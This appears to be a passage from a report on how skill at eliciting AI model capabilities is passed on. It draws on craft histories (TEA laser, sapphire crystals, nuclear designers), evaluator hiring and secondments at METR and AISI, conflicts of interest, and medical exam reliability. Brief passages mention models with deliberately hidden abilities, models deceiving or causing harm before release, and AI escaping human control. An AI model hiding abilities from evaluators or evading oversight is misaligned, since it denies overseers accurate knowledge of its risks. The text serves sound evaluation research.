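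A proper test would have to measure accuracy separately from agreement between teams. The AI Security Institute wanted its protocol to make experiments more reproducible and easier to compare, and a shared checklist may well achieve that. But two teams following the same checklist could agree closely on a score that is far too low. The test would therefore need to include models of known ability and some teams working without the checklist.

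## How have other technical crafts passed on their skill?

Researchers have tracked how skills in older crafts passed from experts to learners, and their studies offer some evidence on whether writing can replace experience. The best-known cases involve a laser, a sapphire crystal and the atomic bomb. The learners had papers, drawings or published results to work from, but still had great difficulty.

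### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build it. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

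The laser was fairly small, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also twice heard of people who failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

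One cause of failure was a wire that was too long. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead from it to the top electrode. The inductance of such a long lead (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

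Visitors could also learn things that weren't true. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British team had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American team had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

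It may still have been possible to write the skill down, since the advice about the wire and the advice about the banister rail would each fit in a sentence. The early papers were also poor teaching material because their writers mainly wanted credit for being first. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that they published enough to prove they had done it but never enough for anyone else to do it. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory set out to follow it, but first phoned its writers to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins published his study before anyone knew whether this attempt would work.

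Learners also depended on whom they knew. Of the 12 contacts through which the skill spread, 11 came from earlier exchanges of information or some personal acquaintance, and one began with a letter to a stranger. The universities saw each other as rivals, so most got help from a government laboratory that was too far ahead to worry about competition from them.

### Measuring a crystal in Moscow and Glasgow

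The TEA laser at least told its builders when they had succeeded, because it either worked or it didn't. Collins later studied a measurement in which a failure was harder to recognise. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, describes how slowly it stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. If it vibrates f times a second, then

Q = πfτ,

where τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, which interested physicists who needed mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. At 40,000 vibrations a second, which was typical of these crystals, a Q of 400 million gives a τ of about 53 minutes, and a Q of 50 million gives less than seven.

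The measurement resembles elicitation because poor technique nearly always lowers the result. Energy can leak out of the crystal through the thread that holds it, the clamp or the remaining air, but very little can make it ring for longer than it should. An experimenter with a low reading therefore has to decide whether the fault is in the crystal or in the experiment. (Tests of models are less tidy, since a leaked answer can raise a score.)

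In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but they got no high reading in either place. The colleague left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of suspending it, but never measured more than about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he returned with another piece, and after a week's work they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford, using American-grown sapphire and with no Russian present.

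The last column of this table is my own judgement of how much of what they learned would fit in a manual.

| What the Glasgow team did before | What they learned from their visitor | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Hung the crystal on steel piano wire | Use fine Chinese silk thread | Yes |
| Used a long suspension, as in a full-size detector | Make it as short as possible | Yes |
| Pumped out air for two and a half hours before every run | Halve the time, and save the best vacuum for the final run | Yes |
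| Greased the wire with a laboratory product | Use lard, or grease from the skin behind the ear | The kind of grease, but not exactly how much |
| Accepted a reading once several runs agreed | Keep making tiny changes for days before believing it | The advice, but not when to stop |

A 1985 book by Braginsky and two colleagues had already mentioned pork fat, and one of its diagrams showed a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the diagram as a rough sketch. The Glasgow team learned which details they had to take literally by watching the Russian physicist work.

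Judging the right amount of grease is the best candidate for a skill that nobody could put into words. One of the Glasgow physicists said he could tell whether there was enough from the band it left on the crystal. However, he said this while explaining a reading that was lower than he expected, so it's weak evidence that he could have predicted the result by eye.

The case for personal contact has other weaknesses. The poor piece of sapphire explains at least some of the team's failure in early 1999, and more skill would not have fixed that. An Australian group reported repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999, with a different kind of suspension. Contact clearly helped the Glasgow team, but other physicists could get the result without it.

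The lesson about repeated runs matters most for evaluators. The leader of the Glasgow team said the team used to be tempted to accept a Q when several runs in a morning gave the same value. Their visitor would keep going for days. Similarly, when a model fails a task the same way ten times, it may have reached its limit, or the evaluator may have repeated the same mistake.

The Glasgow team kept going partly because they trusted their visitor. After a few days in Moscow they believed the Russian results, although they had never seen a high reading. An evaluator may be similarly encouraged if another team has already reported a high score on the same model.

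For people who don't have a visitor, Collins suggested that experimenters publish how hard a result was to get, including how long the first success took, how many attempts it needed and how many a success needs now. In his made-up example, the first success came after 17 months and about 165 runs, and each new sample then took about seven runs. Evaluators could easily do the same. If a team reports that it tried 60 prompts and that the last 30 made no difference, readers can judge a low score much better than if they see only the final prompt.

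### Whether a skill can die out

A skill that people learn only from each other could disappear if they stop practising it. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi apply this argument to nuclear weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* based on their 1995 study. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had enormous computer programs for predicting explosions but did not trust the programs alone. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured energy came within 25% of it. They said a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to put what designers know into a secret textbook but found it "too dynamic".

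The history of the bomb partly supports them. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American design, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid most of the work. The British project still took five years, and its leaders eventually changed the design. Most of the problems in both countries were practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or gaps.

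MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, their successors would have to reinvent the weapons, even with all the documents. A three-year pause in testing that began in 1958 gives some idea of what happens sooner. Without full tests to correct them, the American designers relied more on their computer programs and grew more confident in them, especially as some of the older staff left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

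There are good objections to this argument, many of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raised. Some of the designers had a motive to exaggerate because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, although laboratory staff who supported a ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered. The designers worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a cruder bomb might need much less judgement. The British and Soviet projects also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so we can't tell from their length how long the design alone would have taken. Anyone starting again would know that a bomb was possible, which the first designers did not. Other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have worked, even though most of those countries had little or no contact with experienced designers.

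An American experiment in the 1960s is another counter-example. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They submitted a design in 1967, after about three years of part-time work. But nobody built it, so they never faced the practical problems that had held up the British and Soviet teams.

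The United States has since had to maintain its weapons without exploding any. In 2005, Linton Brooks, the official in charge, told Slate that the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*). The laboratories now train people with smaller experiments and supercomputer simulations. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers argue that this work builds and tests judgement as nuclear tests once did, although others dispute this. The work gives newcomers practice, but they can no longer check their judgement against a full nuclear test.

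### Novices in a biology laboratory

These histories can't separate the effect of personal contact from other influences. A randomised trial can do this better, because chance decides who gets which kind of help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

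All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also ask the leading AI models of the time. Nobody had a human teacher. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
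| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from success being about a quarter as likely with the models to 2.6 times as likely. People with AI models got further in most of the procedures and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which suggests a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this was also uncertain.

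Both groups in the trial practised for eight weeks, so it measured what a model adds to practice, videos and written sources, not whether advice can replace practice. It also didn't measure how much a human teacher would have helped, since neither group had one. The low completion rates suggest that eight weeks of working alone isn't enough for most novices, who might have needed more time, a written protocol or someone to watch.

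Some of the advice was also wrong, and when participants had to assemble DNA, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People who used them ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. These mistakes were failures of explicit knowledge, and newer models may make fewer of them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which is a better clue about tacit skill. Videos can show how someone handles a pipette or a dish of cells, which is hard to describe in words. Testers of AI models work mostly with text, so a recording of a colleague's screen might be a fair equivalent for them.

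### Measuring what auditors know

Financial auditors have more in common with model evaluators than biologists or bomb designers do. They inspect something that another organisation has made, follow long written standards, and have to decide when they have looked hard enough. *Tacit Managerial versus Technical Knowledge as Determinants of Audit Expertise in the Field*, a 1997 study by Hun-Tong Tan and Robert Libby, compared auditors whom their firm rated highly with lower-rated colleagues. It measured their technical knowledge, problem-solving ability and tacit knowledge about managing.

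Researchers have measured auditors' tacit knowledge with a method that psychologists developed for business managers. People read about a situation at work and rate several possible responses, without having to explain their ratings. Their scores depend on how closely their ratings match those of experienced managers. Audit managers whom their firm rated more highly also scored higher on tacit knowledge. In 2018, Bol, Estep, Moers and Peecher studied the role of tacit knowledge in auditors' expertise and in how firms develop their staff.

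This work shows that a written test can detect differences in knowledge that people may never have put into words. But Tan and Libby's test covered managing people, tasks and one's own career. It did not measure whether someone could spot false accounts, a skill closer to what a model evaluator needs. The firm's ratings are also an imperfect standard, because a manager can impress colleagues and clients while missing an error that nobody discovers.

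Scoring people by their agreement with experts is also risky in a field that changes quickly. On a test marked in 2026 according to the older view that very long runs waste money, a newcomer who correctly suggested a much larger budget would have lost points.

### How model-probing differs

Laser builders could not copy the length of a wire that nobody had thought to mention. Evaluators have an advantage because their scaffold, settings and prompts are already in files. If a team shares all of its files, a second team can copy an important detail even if neither team knows it matters. The second team can then use the transcripts to check whether the model behaves the same way. Many of the visits in Collins's studies would have been unnecessary if a laser or a suspended crystal could have been copied like this.

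Evaluators can also repeat their work far more quickly. The Glasgow team got through 20 suspensions in three weeks, whereas an evaluator can run hundreds of short tests in a day. A beginner in evaluation can therefore get much more practice than someone learning to build a laser, though not always the feedback needed to learn from it.

The comparison is less encouraging when it comes to time. Glasgow succeeded about a year after the first visit, and the effort was worthwhile because sapphire had not changed since the Russians first measured it. An evaluator who spent a year learning the quirks of one model would probably finish after its developer had replaced it. The habit of doubting a low result even when several runs agree should stay useful much longer than tricks specific to one model, the equivalents of silk thread or lard.

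Collins expected every new experiment to go through a stage in which people don't yet fully understand it and have to pass on part of the skill in person. For sapphire, that stage was ending when he wrote, and physicists were already working out a more routine method. Each new kind of AI model could begin another such stage. Evaluators would then have to keep visiting each other, or at least exchanging files and talking, even if they had written down everything they learned about the previous kind.

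## How does elicitation skill move between AI companies, institutes and evaluators?

Several people who built the best-known outside evaluators had worked at AI companies first. Their moves are on the public record, but any claim that they brought elicitation skill with them is mostly inference, because employers announce appointments without reporting what new hires go on to teach their colleagues.

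### People who changed jobs

Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit started by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AISI. Jade Leung went from OpenAI's governance team to AISI, where she became chief technology officer. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Britain's Cabinet Office credited her with helping to build the institute's technical research capability.

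These careers are consistent with evaluators having got their skill from the companies, but they don't prove it. METR's staff had tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before METR published its elicitation guidelines in 2024, and they could have learned much of what they wrote down from that testing. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, and building a research team takes hiring and money as well as knowledge of how to test a model.

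Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, also moved to METR in September 2026 (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*, 2026). In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explained that the public cannot see what is happening inside the companies and that he wanted to show that independent checks are possible. He did not mention teaching METR how Anthropic tests its models, but he may do so as far as his duties to Anthropic allow. Leading a research team there probably gave him a good sense of how its models behave.

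People also move from institutes to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Her background was in law and economic policy, so she probably brought little skill at probing models. Others move between evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, calls the whole pattern a revolving door. One example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who had earlier been a founding adviser at Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. Another is Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight and was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

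A few named examples can't show how common such moves are. Measuring that would require following everyone who left a particular team over several years, including those who joined a rival company or left AI, and recording what work each person did. The well-known cases are mostly leaders. An engineer who spent three years repairing scaffolds might have more of the skill that evaluators need, but newspapers wouldn't report that engineer's new job.

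Skill can also spread without anyone changing jobs. The CORE-Bench leaderboard team learned of a better scaffold from Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini. This is better evidence of skill passing from a company to an evaluator than any of the appointments, because the scores before and after are known. But the team learned of a discovery that can be stated in one sentence, and Carlini's reasons for suspecting the first score may have been harder to pass on.

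### Testing together

In 2024 the US and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Arrangements like this let a team see where its colleagues got a different answer and ask why. An appendix to the joint report also records part of the method, the prompt that the American team used to grade safeguards automatically. The report doesn't show how much either team changed its practice afterwards.

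On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

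METR had already seen internal material in a 2025 pilot review, when Anthropic gave it some unredacted documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. An employee who is asked why a test failed will mention only what they think is worth mentioning. Someone at the next desk can notice habits the employee leaves out, for example that they always read the transcripts of the shortest runs first. British physicists picked up this kind of detail by visiting a laboratory with a working laser, so six people with desks at Anthropic could learn a good deal about elicitation that interviews would not bring out.

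So far there is no evidence either way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement, but it is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It wasn't designed to test whether METR's staff had become better at eliciting capabilities. Anthropic's engineers could also pick up habits from METR, which has spent years studying how tests go wrong.

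Skill also moves through shared offices. METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some staff from AI companies. Publicly available software is another channel, and AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use. MATS, a research training programme, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at AI companies. A newcomer whose mentor criticises their experiments for weeks has a reasonable chance of picking up judgement as well as technique, but a mentor in a different part of safety research may never teach them elicitation.

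A secondment, in which one organisation lends a person to another for a fixed time, would suit this kind of skill well. An engineer from a company could spend two months helping AISI tune a scaffold, and an AISI researcher could work at the company and bring back what they learned. But the engineer would depend on the company for promotion, so AISI might hesitate to let them help decide whether a failure in their employer's model was real.

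### What people may not pass on

Evaluators who are given access inside a company agree to keep some of what they see secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, though METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster, a category that could easily include a good elicitation method.

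Confidentiality also limits what people can explain after they change jobs. Suppose a former employee knows from internal tests that a certain model stops working on a task whenever a tool returns an empty file. At an evaluator, they can routinely check for empty files, which is ordinary good practice, but explaining why they check this model with particular care might reveal a confidential result. Their new colleagues could then copy the habit without learning the reason, and would be unlikely to know when it had stopped being useful.

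Companies also restrict moves between rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that stop some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months. Depending on their wording, these clauses might still allow researchers to join a nonprofit evaluator, which is not obviously a competitor.

Governments can also block a route by which this skill moves. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites Politico reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to a request for confirmation when the article appeared.

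By that account, the request was for a delay, not a permanent ban, and AISI can still study a model after its public release. But testing before release lets an institute work with a developer's engineers on a problem that neither has seen before, while its findings can still affect the release. If AISI repeatedly gets access late, its staff will get less practice with models while they are new. A rule that American authorities go first would also separate the two governments' evaluators, who tested a model jointly in 2024, when they could learn most from each other.

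### Too few evaluators

Evaluators have money but not enough people. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That month, Business Insider reported that METR could not fill some posts, with salaries of up to about $503,000. Even at that salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, before computing and other costs.

New laws could quickly increase demand for outside auditors and evaluators. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a bill before the Massachusetts legislature that would require yearly audits of AI companies' compliance and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Illinois passed a lighter auditing requirement in July. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions involved. Advocates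 of outside auditing warned that training more people could take longer than many realise.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose the Massachusetts bill covered five developers, and each needed three risk evaluations a year. If an evaluation occupied six people for two months, the 15 evaluations would take

15 × 6 × 2 = 180 person-months,

or 15 people working full-time. If each evaluation needed a separate team for the four areas that the American and British institutes tested in 2024, the total would be 60. The yearly compliance audits would add to this, as would other states and countries that wanted their own. So the work might need dozens or perhaps a few hundred people, which is tiny compared with financial auditing. It is still a lot if most of the people who can do it already work for the companies.

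Better manuals and shared software might ease the shortage of skilled evaluators within months. But if newcomers need long practice beside an expert, each expert can train only a few at a time and has less time for testing while doing so. Newcomers also need models to practise on. A government could train a hundred evaluators, but if companies gave only six of them access to the newest models, at most six could gain experience with those models.

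High pay at one evaluator can make hiring harder for everyone else. An evaluator that offers half a million dollars may take people from a public institute, which leaves the total number of outside evaluators unchanged. Hiring from an AI company increases that number but raises a different problem.

### Close enough to learn, far enough to judge

If elicitation skill spreads only when people work together, outside evaluators need to hire from the companies or work inside them. Either way, they may be judging former colleagues, friends or possible future employers. An evaluator with no such ties might be more independent but miss what a model can do.

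Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is already too close. METR disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges treats the shared office at Constellation as a weakness, although it may also help METR's staff keep up with how models behave.

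Some ties come from shared beliefs rather than money or friendship. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety. Evaluators who share the movement's fears might be too quick to see danger, while having friends at an AI company might make them too slow. Benton's essay shows how hard it is to guess which way someone will lean. He writes warmly of his former colleagues at Anthropic, but he also accuses every leading company of investing too little in safety.

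The hope of a future job may influence evaluators more than a past job does. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is assessing and offers him a job there at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is harsh. Both prospects could lead him to soften the report, even if the company never pays him.

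METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report working only from the internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. This is mildly reassuring, but a record of censorship would not show whether reviewers in such a position soften a draft before the company sees it. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it still decides whether to invite METR back.

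Evaluators have a good reason to work inside AI companies that has nothing to do with skill. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. Whether it does may depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings. Even the most skilled evaluator cannot assess those from outside by testing a finished model. So a perfect manual for elicitation would not remove the conflict between working closely with a company and staying independent of it.

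Other industries manage this conflict with rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares AI with the many fields in which independent auditors review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors work on the premises of the organisations they inspect, but they answer to a public authority, and the company can't remove them if it dislikes a report.

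The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluation called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A cooling-off period, during which someone who has left a company may not evaluate it, would deal with recent jobs, but some of the skill that made the person worth hiring would be lost during the wait. If half of what someone knows about particular models went out of date every six months, a quarter would still be useful after a year and about 6% after two years, though broader habits would last longer.

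It might be better to bar people only from judging their former employer. Benton could work on Google's models and Engels on Anthropic's, and both could use their general skill immediately. The evaluator would lose their inside knowledge of one company, though a colleague could still ask them general questions. Both new hires would also have to give up any shares, since a shareholder in one company has a reason to be hard on its rivals. Anthropic already holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

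Disclosure is less burdensome but also less effective. Because METR is open about its social ties, readers can treat its judgements with more caution, but they can't tell how much more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If the evidence is public, someone with no ties to the evaluator can examine it and disagree. But if the company has redacted the evidence and the evaluator can't fully explain their judgement, readers have to rely on the evaluator's reputation.

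Some evidence will stay secret because it could help attackers or competitors. A company could let two evaluators with different personal and business ties examine such evidence separately. Accenture's staff may have fewer friends in AI safety than METR's, though Accenture may have business interests. If the two evaluators agreed, friendship would be less likely to explain their conclusion. Both would need to be skilled at the work, though. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

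Public institutes could also train their own evaluators, so that a later generation would never have worked for a company. These evaluators would not depend on the companies for their salaries, and they could practise on models that anyone can download. Their first teachers would still come largely from the companies, as some of the institutes' early leaders did. Sara Jacobs, a member of the US Congress, told Irwin that a bill she was preparing would have the government do some of the auditing until enough independent organisations exist. Public staff could learn from doing these audits, provided they get access to the models.

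### How to tell whether skill has moved

A researcher could settle part of the question using evaluators' own records, which usually show who changed their software and when. The researcher could look for changes that a new arrival introduced and interview the team about where the ideas came from, then run the scaffold from before the person arrived and the one from six months after on the same older model. If the score rose from 50% to 65%, for example, the newcomer might have helped.

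The whole field may have improved in those six months, so the researcher would also need to look at an evaluator that had hired nobody. If that evaluator's score on the same model rose from 50% to 60%, only five of the 15 points could be credited to the newcomer. With only two organisations to compare, even those five points could be due to chance or a larger computing budget. Evaluators that can attract a star researcher may also have been improving faster anyway.

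Randomly assigned secondments would give a clearer answer. All the evaluator teams would receive a company's scaffolds, prompts and transcripts, and some would also spend a month working beside the people who made them. Every team would then test models with deliberately hidden abilities. If the teams with only the files recovered 60% of the hidden ability and the others recovered 80%, the extra 20 points would come from the month together, whether through demonstrations, conversation or more supervised practice. To separate out the effect of practice, another group could spend the month practising alone. If files alone worked as well as files plus the secondment, evaluators would have less reason to hire from the companies they judge, and companies could help them most by handing over the files.

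## How does medicine examine judgement that it cannot fully write down?

An institute that hires an evaluator because they once worked at a leading AI company treats that career as evidence of skill. Medical licensing authorities want more than that before they let a doctor treat patients alone. Over the past fifty years, medical schools and examining bodies have developed several ways to test clinical judgement, even though part of it is tacit, as Polanyi argued about diagnosis. All have faults, but researchers have measured those faults in some detail.

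Medical educators usually start from the four-level pyramid of clinical ability that the American educator George Miller set out in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller thought that medical practice was too complex for any single method to assess, and that each level needed its own method.

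| Level | What the candidate does | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Recalls facts, such as the causes of chest pain | Multiple-choice test |
| Knows how | Works out on paper what is wrong with a patient | Written cases, script concordance test |
| Shows how | Examines and advises a simulated patient | Objective structured clinical examination |
| Does | Treats real patients at work | Mini clinical evaluation exercise, entrustment decisions |

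A student at Miller's "knows how" level can reason correctly about a written case and still be clumsy with a patient. Ryle used "knowing how" to mean a different ability, one that appears only when the student has to perform.

St Emlyn's cautions in *Assessment framework* that testing someone at a higher level of the pyramid doesn't automatically make the assessment better. For example, a supervisor could watch a trainee for a month without seeing a severe allergic reaction, but an examiner can stage one at any time.

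### Timed stations and simulated patients

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format that dates from the 1970s, candidates move round a circuit of timed stations. At most stations they meet a standardised patient, someone who has learned to portray an illness the same way for every candidate. *The Use of Standardized Patient Assessments for Certification and Licensure Decisions* (Boulet, Smee and colleagues, 2009) describes how Canada and the United States made such exams a national requirement for doctors.

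Canada introduced a practical examination in 1992, after licensing authorities grew worried about the number and nature of complaints about doctors. The existing written examination didn't test how candidates behaved with patients. The new one had 20 stations, which the organisers later cut to 12, and a doctor in each room scored the candidate. The number of candidates rose from 401 in 1992 to 3,481 in 2007.

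The American version, Step 2 Clinical Skills, began in 2004 and had 12 stations. Candidates had up to 15 minutes with each patient and another ten to write up their findings. The patients filled in the checklists and rating scales, and doctors marked only the written notes. Research on an earlier examination for foreign graduates supported this, as it had found that patients and doctors gave comparable scores. Candidates had to pass separately on the clinical encounter, communication and spoken English, so good communication could not make up for a poor physical examination. The programme ran more than 1.4 million encounters in under four years.

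Canada's pass marks show how examiners can use judgement that they haven't put into words. The organisers used the borderline group method, in which examiners score each candidate and also give an overall verdict. Examiners have to recognise a borderline performance, but they never have to explain what makes it borderline. The pass mark for a station is the average score of the candidates whom the examiners considered borderline. If ten candidates at a chest-pain station seem borderline and average 62% on the scoring sheet, the pass mark is 62%.

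### How many stations are enough

A student who handles chest pain well may be poor at dizziness, perhaps because they have seen much more of one than the other. Medical educators call this case specificity. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on which cases come up, so an examination with few stations can be unfair even if every examiner marks perfectly.

Researchers measure this with reliability, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between candidates. A reliability of 1 means an equivalent examination would produce the same scores, and 0 means the scores are pure chance. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 estimates from 39 studies and found an average reliability across stations of 0.66. *Acceptability of the 8-case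 objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a common standard of at least 0.90 for certification and 0.80 to 0.89 for end-of-course examinations.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when an examination gets longer. If r is the current reliability and the new examination is n times as long, the new reliability is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

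Canada's examination provides real numbers to put into it. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, studied doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996, when only three or four of the 20 cases tested communication. The communication score had a reliability of 0.41. Suppose this came from four cases. Tripling them to 12 would give

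(3 × 0.41) / (1 + 2 × 0.41) = 1.23 / 1.82 ≈ 0.68.

The examiners scaled scores to a standard deviation of 100, so the typical error in one candidate's score is 100 × √(1 − reliability).

| Communication cases | Reliability | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 77 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 65 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 57 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 44 |
| 52 | 0.90 | 32 |

With four cases, a doctor who deserves 500 could easily score 430 or 570. Adding eight cases raises reliability by 0.27, but going from 24 to 52 adds only 0.09. At ten minutes each, 52 cases would take almost nine hours without a break and would test only communication. The formula also assumes the new cases are as good as the old ones.

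Tamblyn and colleagues recommended using about 10 to 14 cases before passing or failing a candidate on communication, and Canada increased its number of cases in response. By this calculation, 10 to 14 cases give a reliability of about 0.63 to 0.71, well below the 0.90 standard. Even the overall score, which used all 20 cases, had a reliability of only 0.77. National licensing bodies have therefore made decisions about people's careers with less precision than the textbook standard.

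Park and colleagues analysed an examination in which 439 Korean students each saw eight cases, with about 20 checklist items per case. Reliability was between 0.69 and 0.71 on the four examination days. The researchers concluded that adding items to each case, the cheaper option, would improve reliability more than adding cases.

Their figures don't seem to support this. On the first day, lasting differences between students made up 1.45% of the variation in item scores. Another 2.60% came from students doing better on some cases than others, and 42.58% from how individual students did on particular items, plus random error. With eight cases and 163 items, reliability is

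1.45 / (1.45 + 2.60/8 + 42.58/163) ≈ 0.71.

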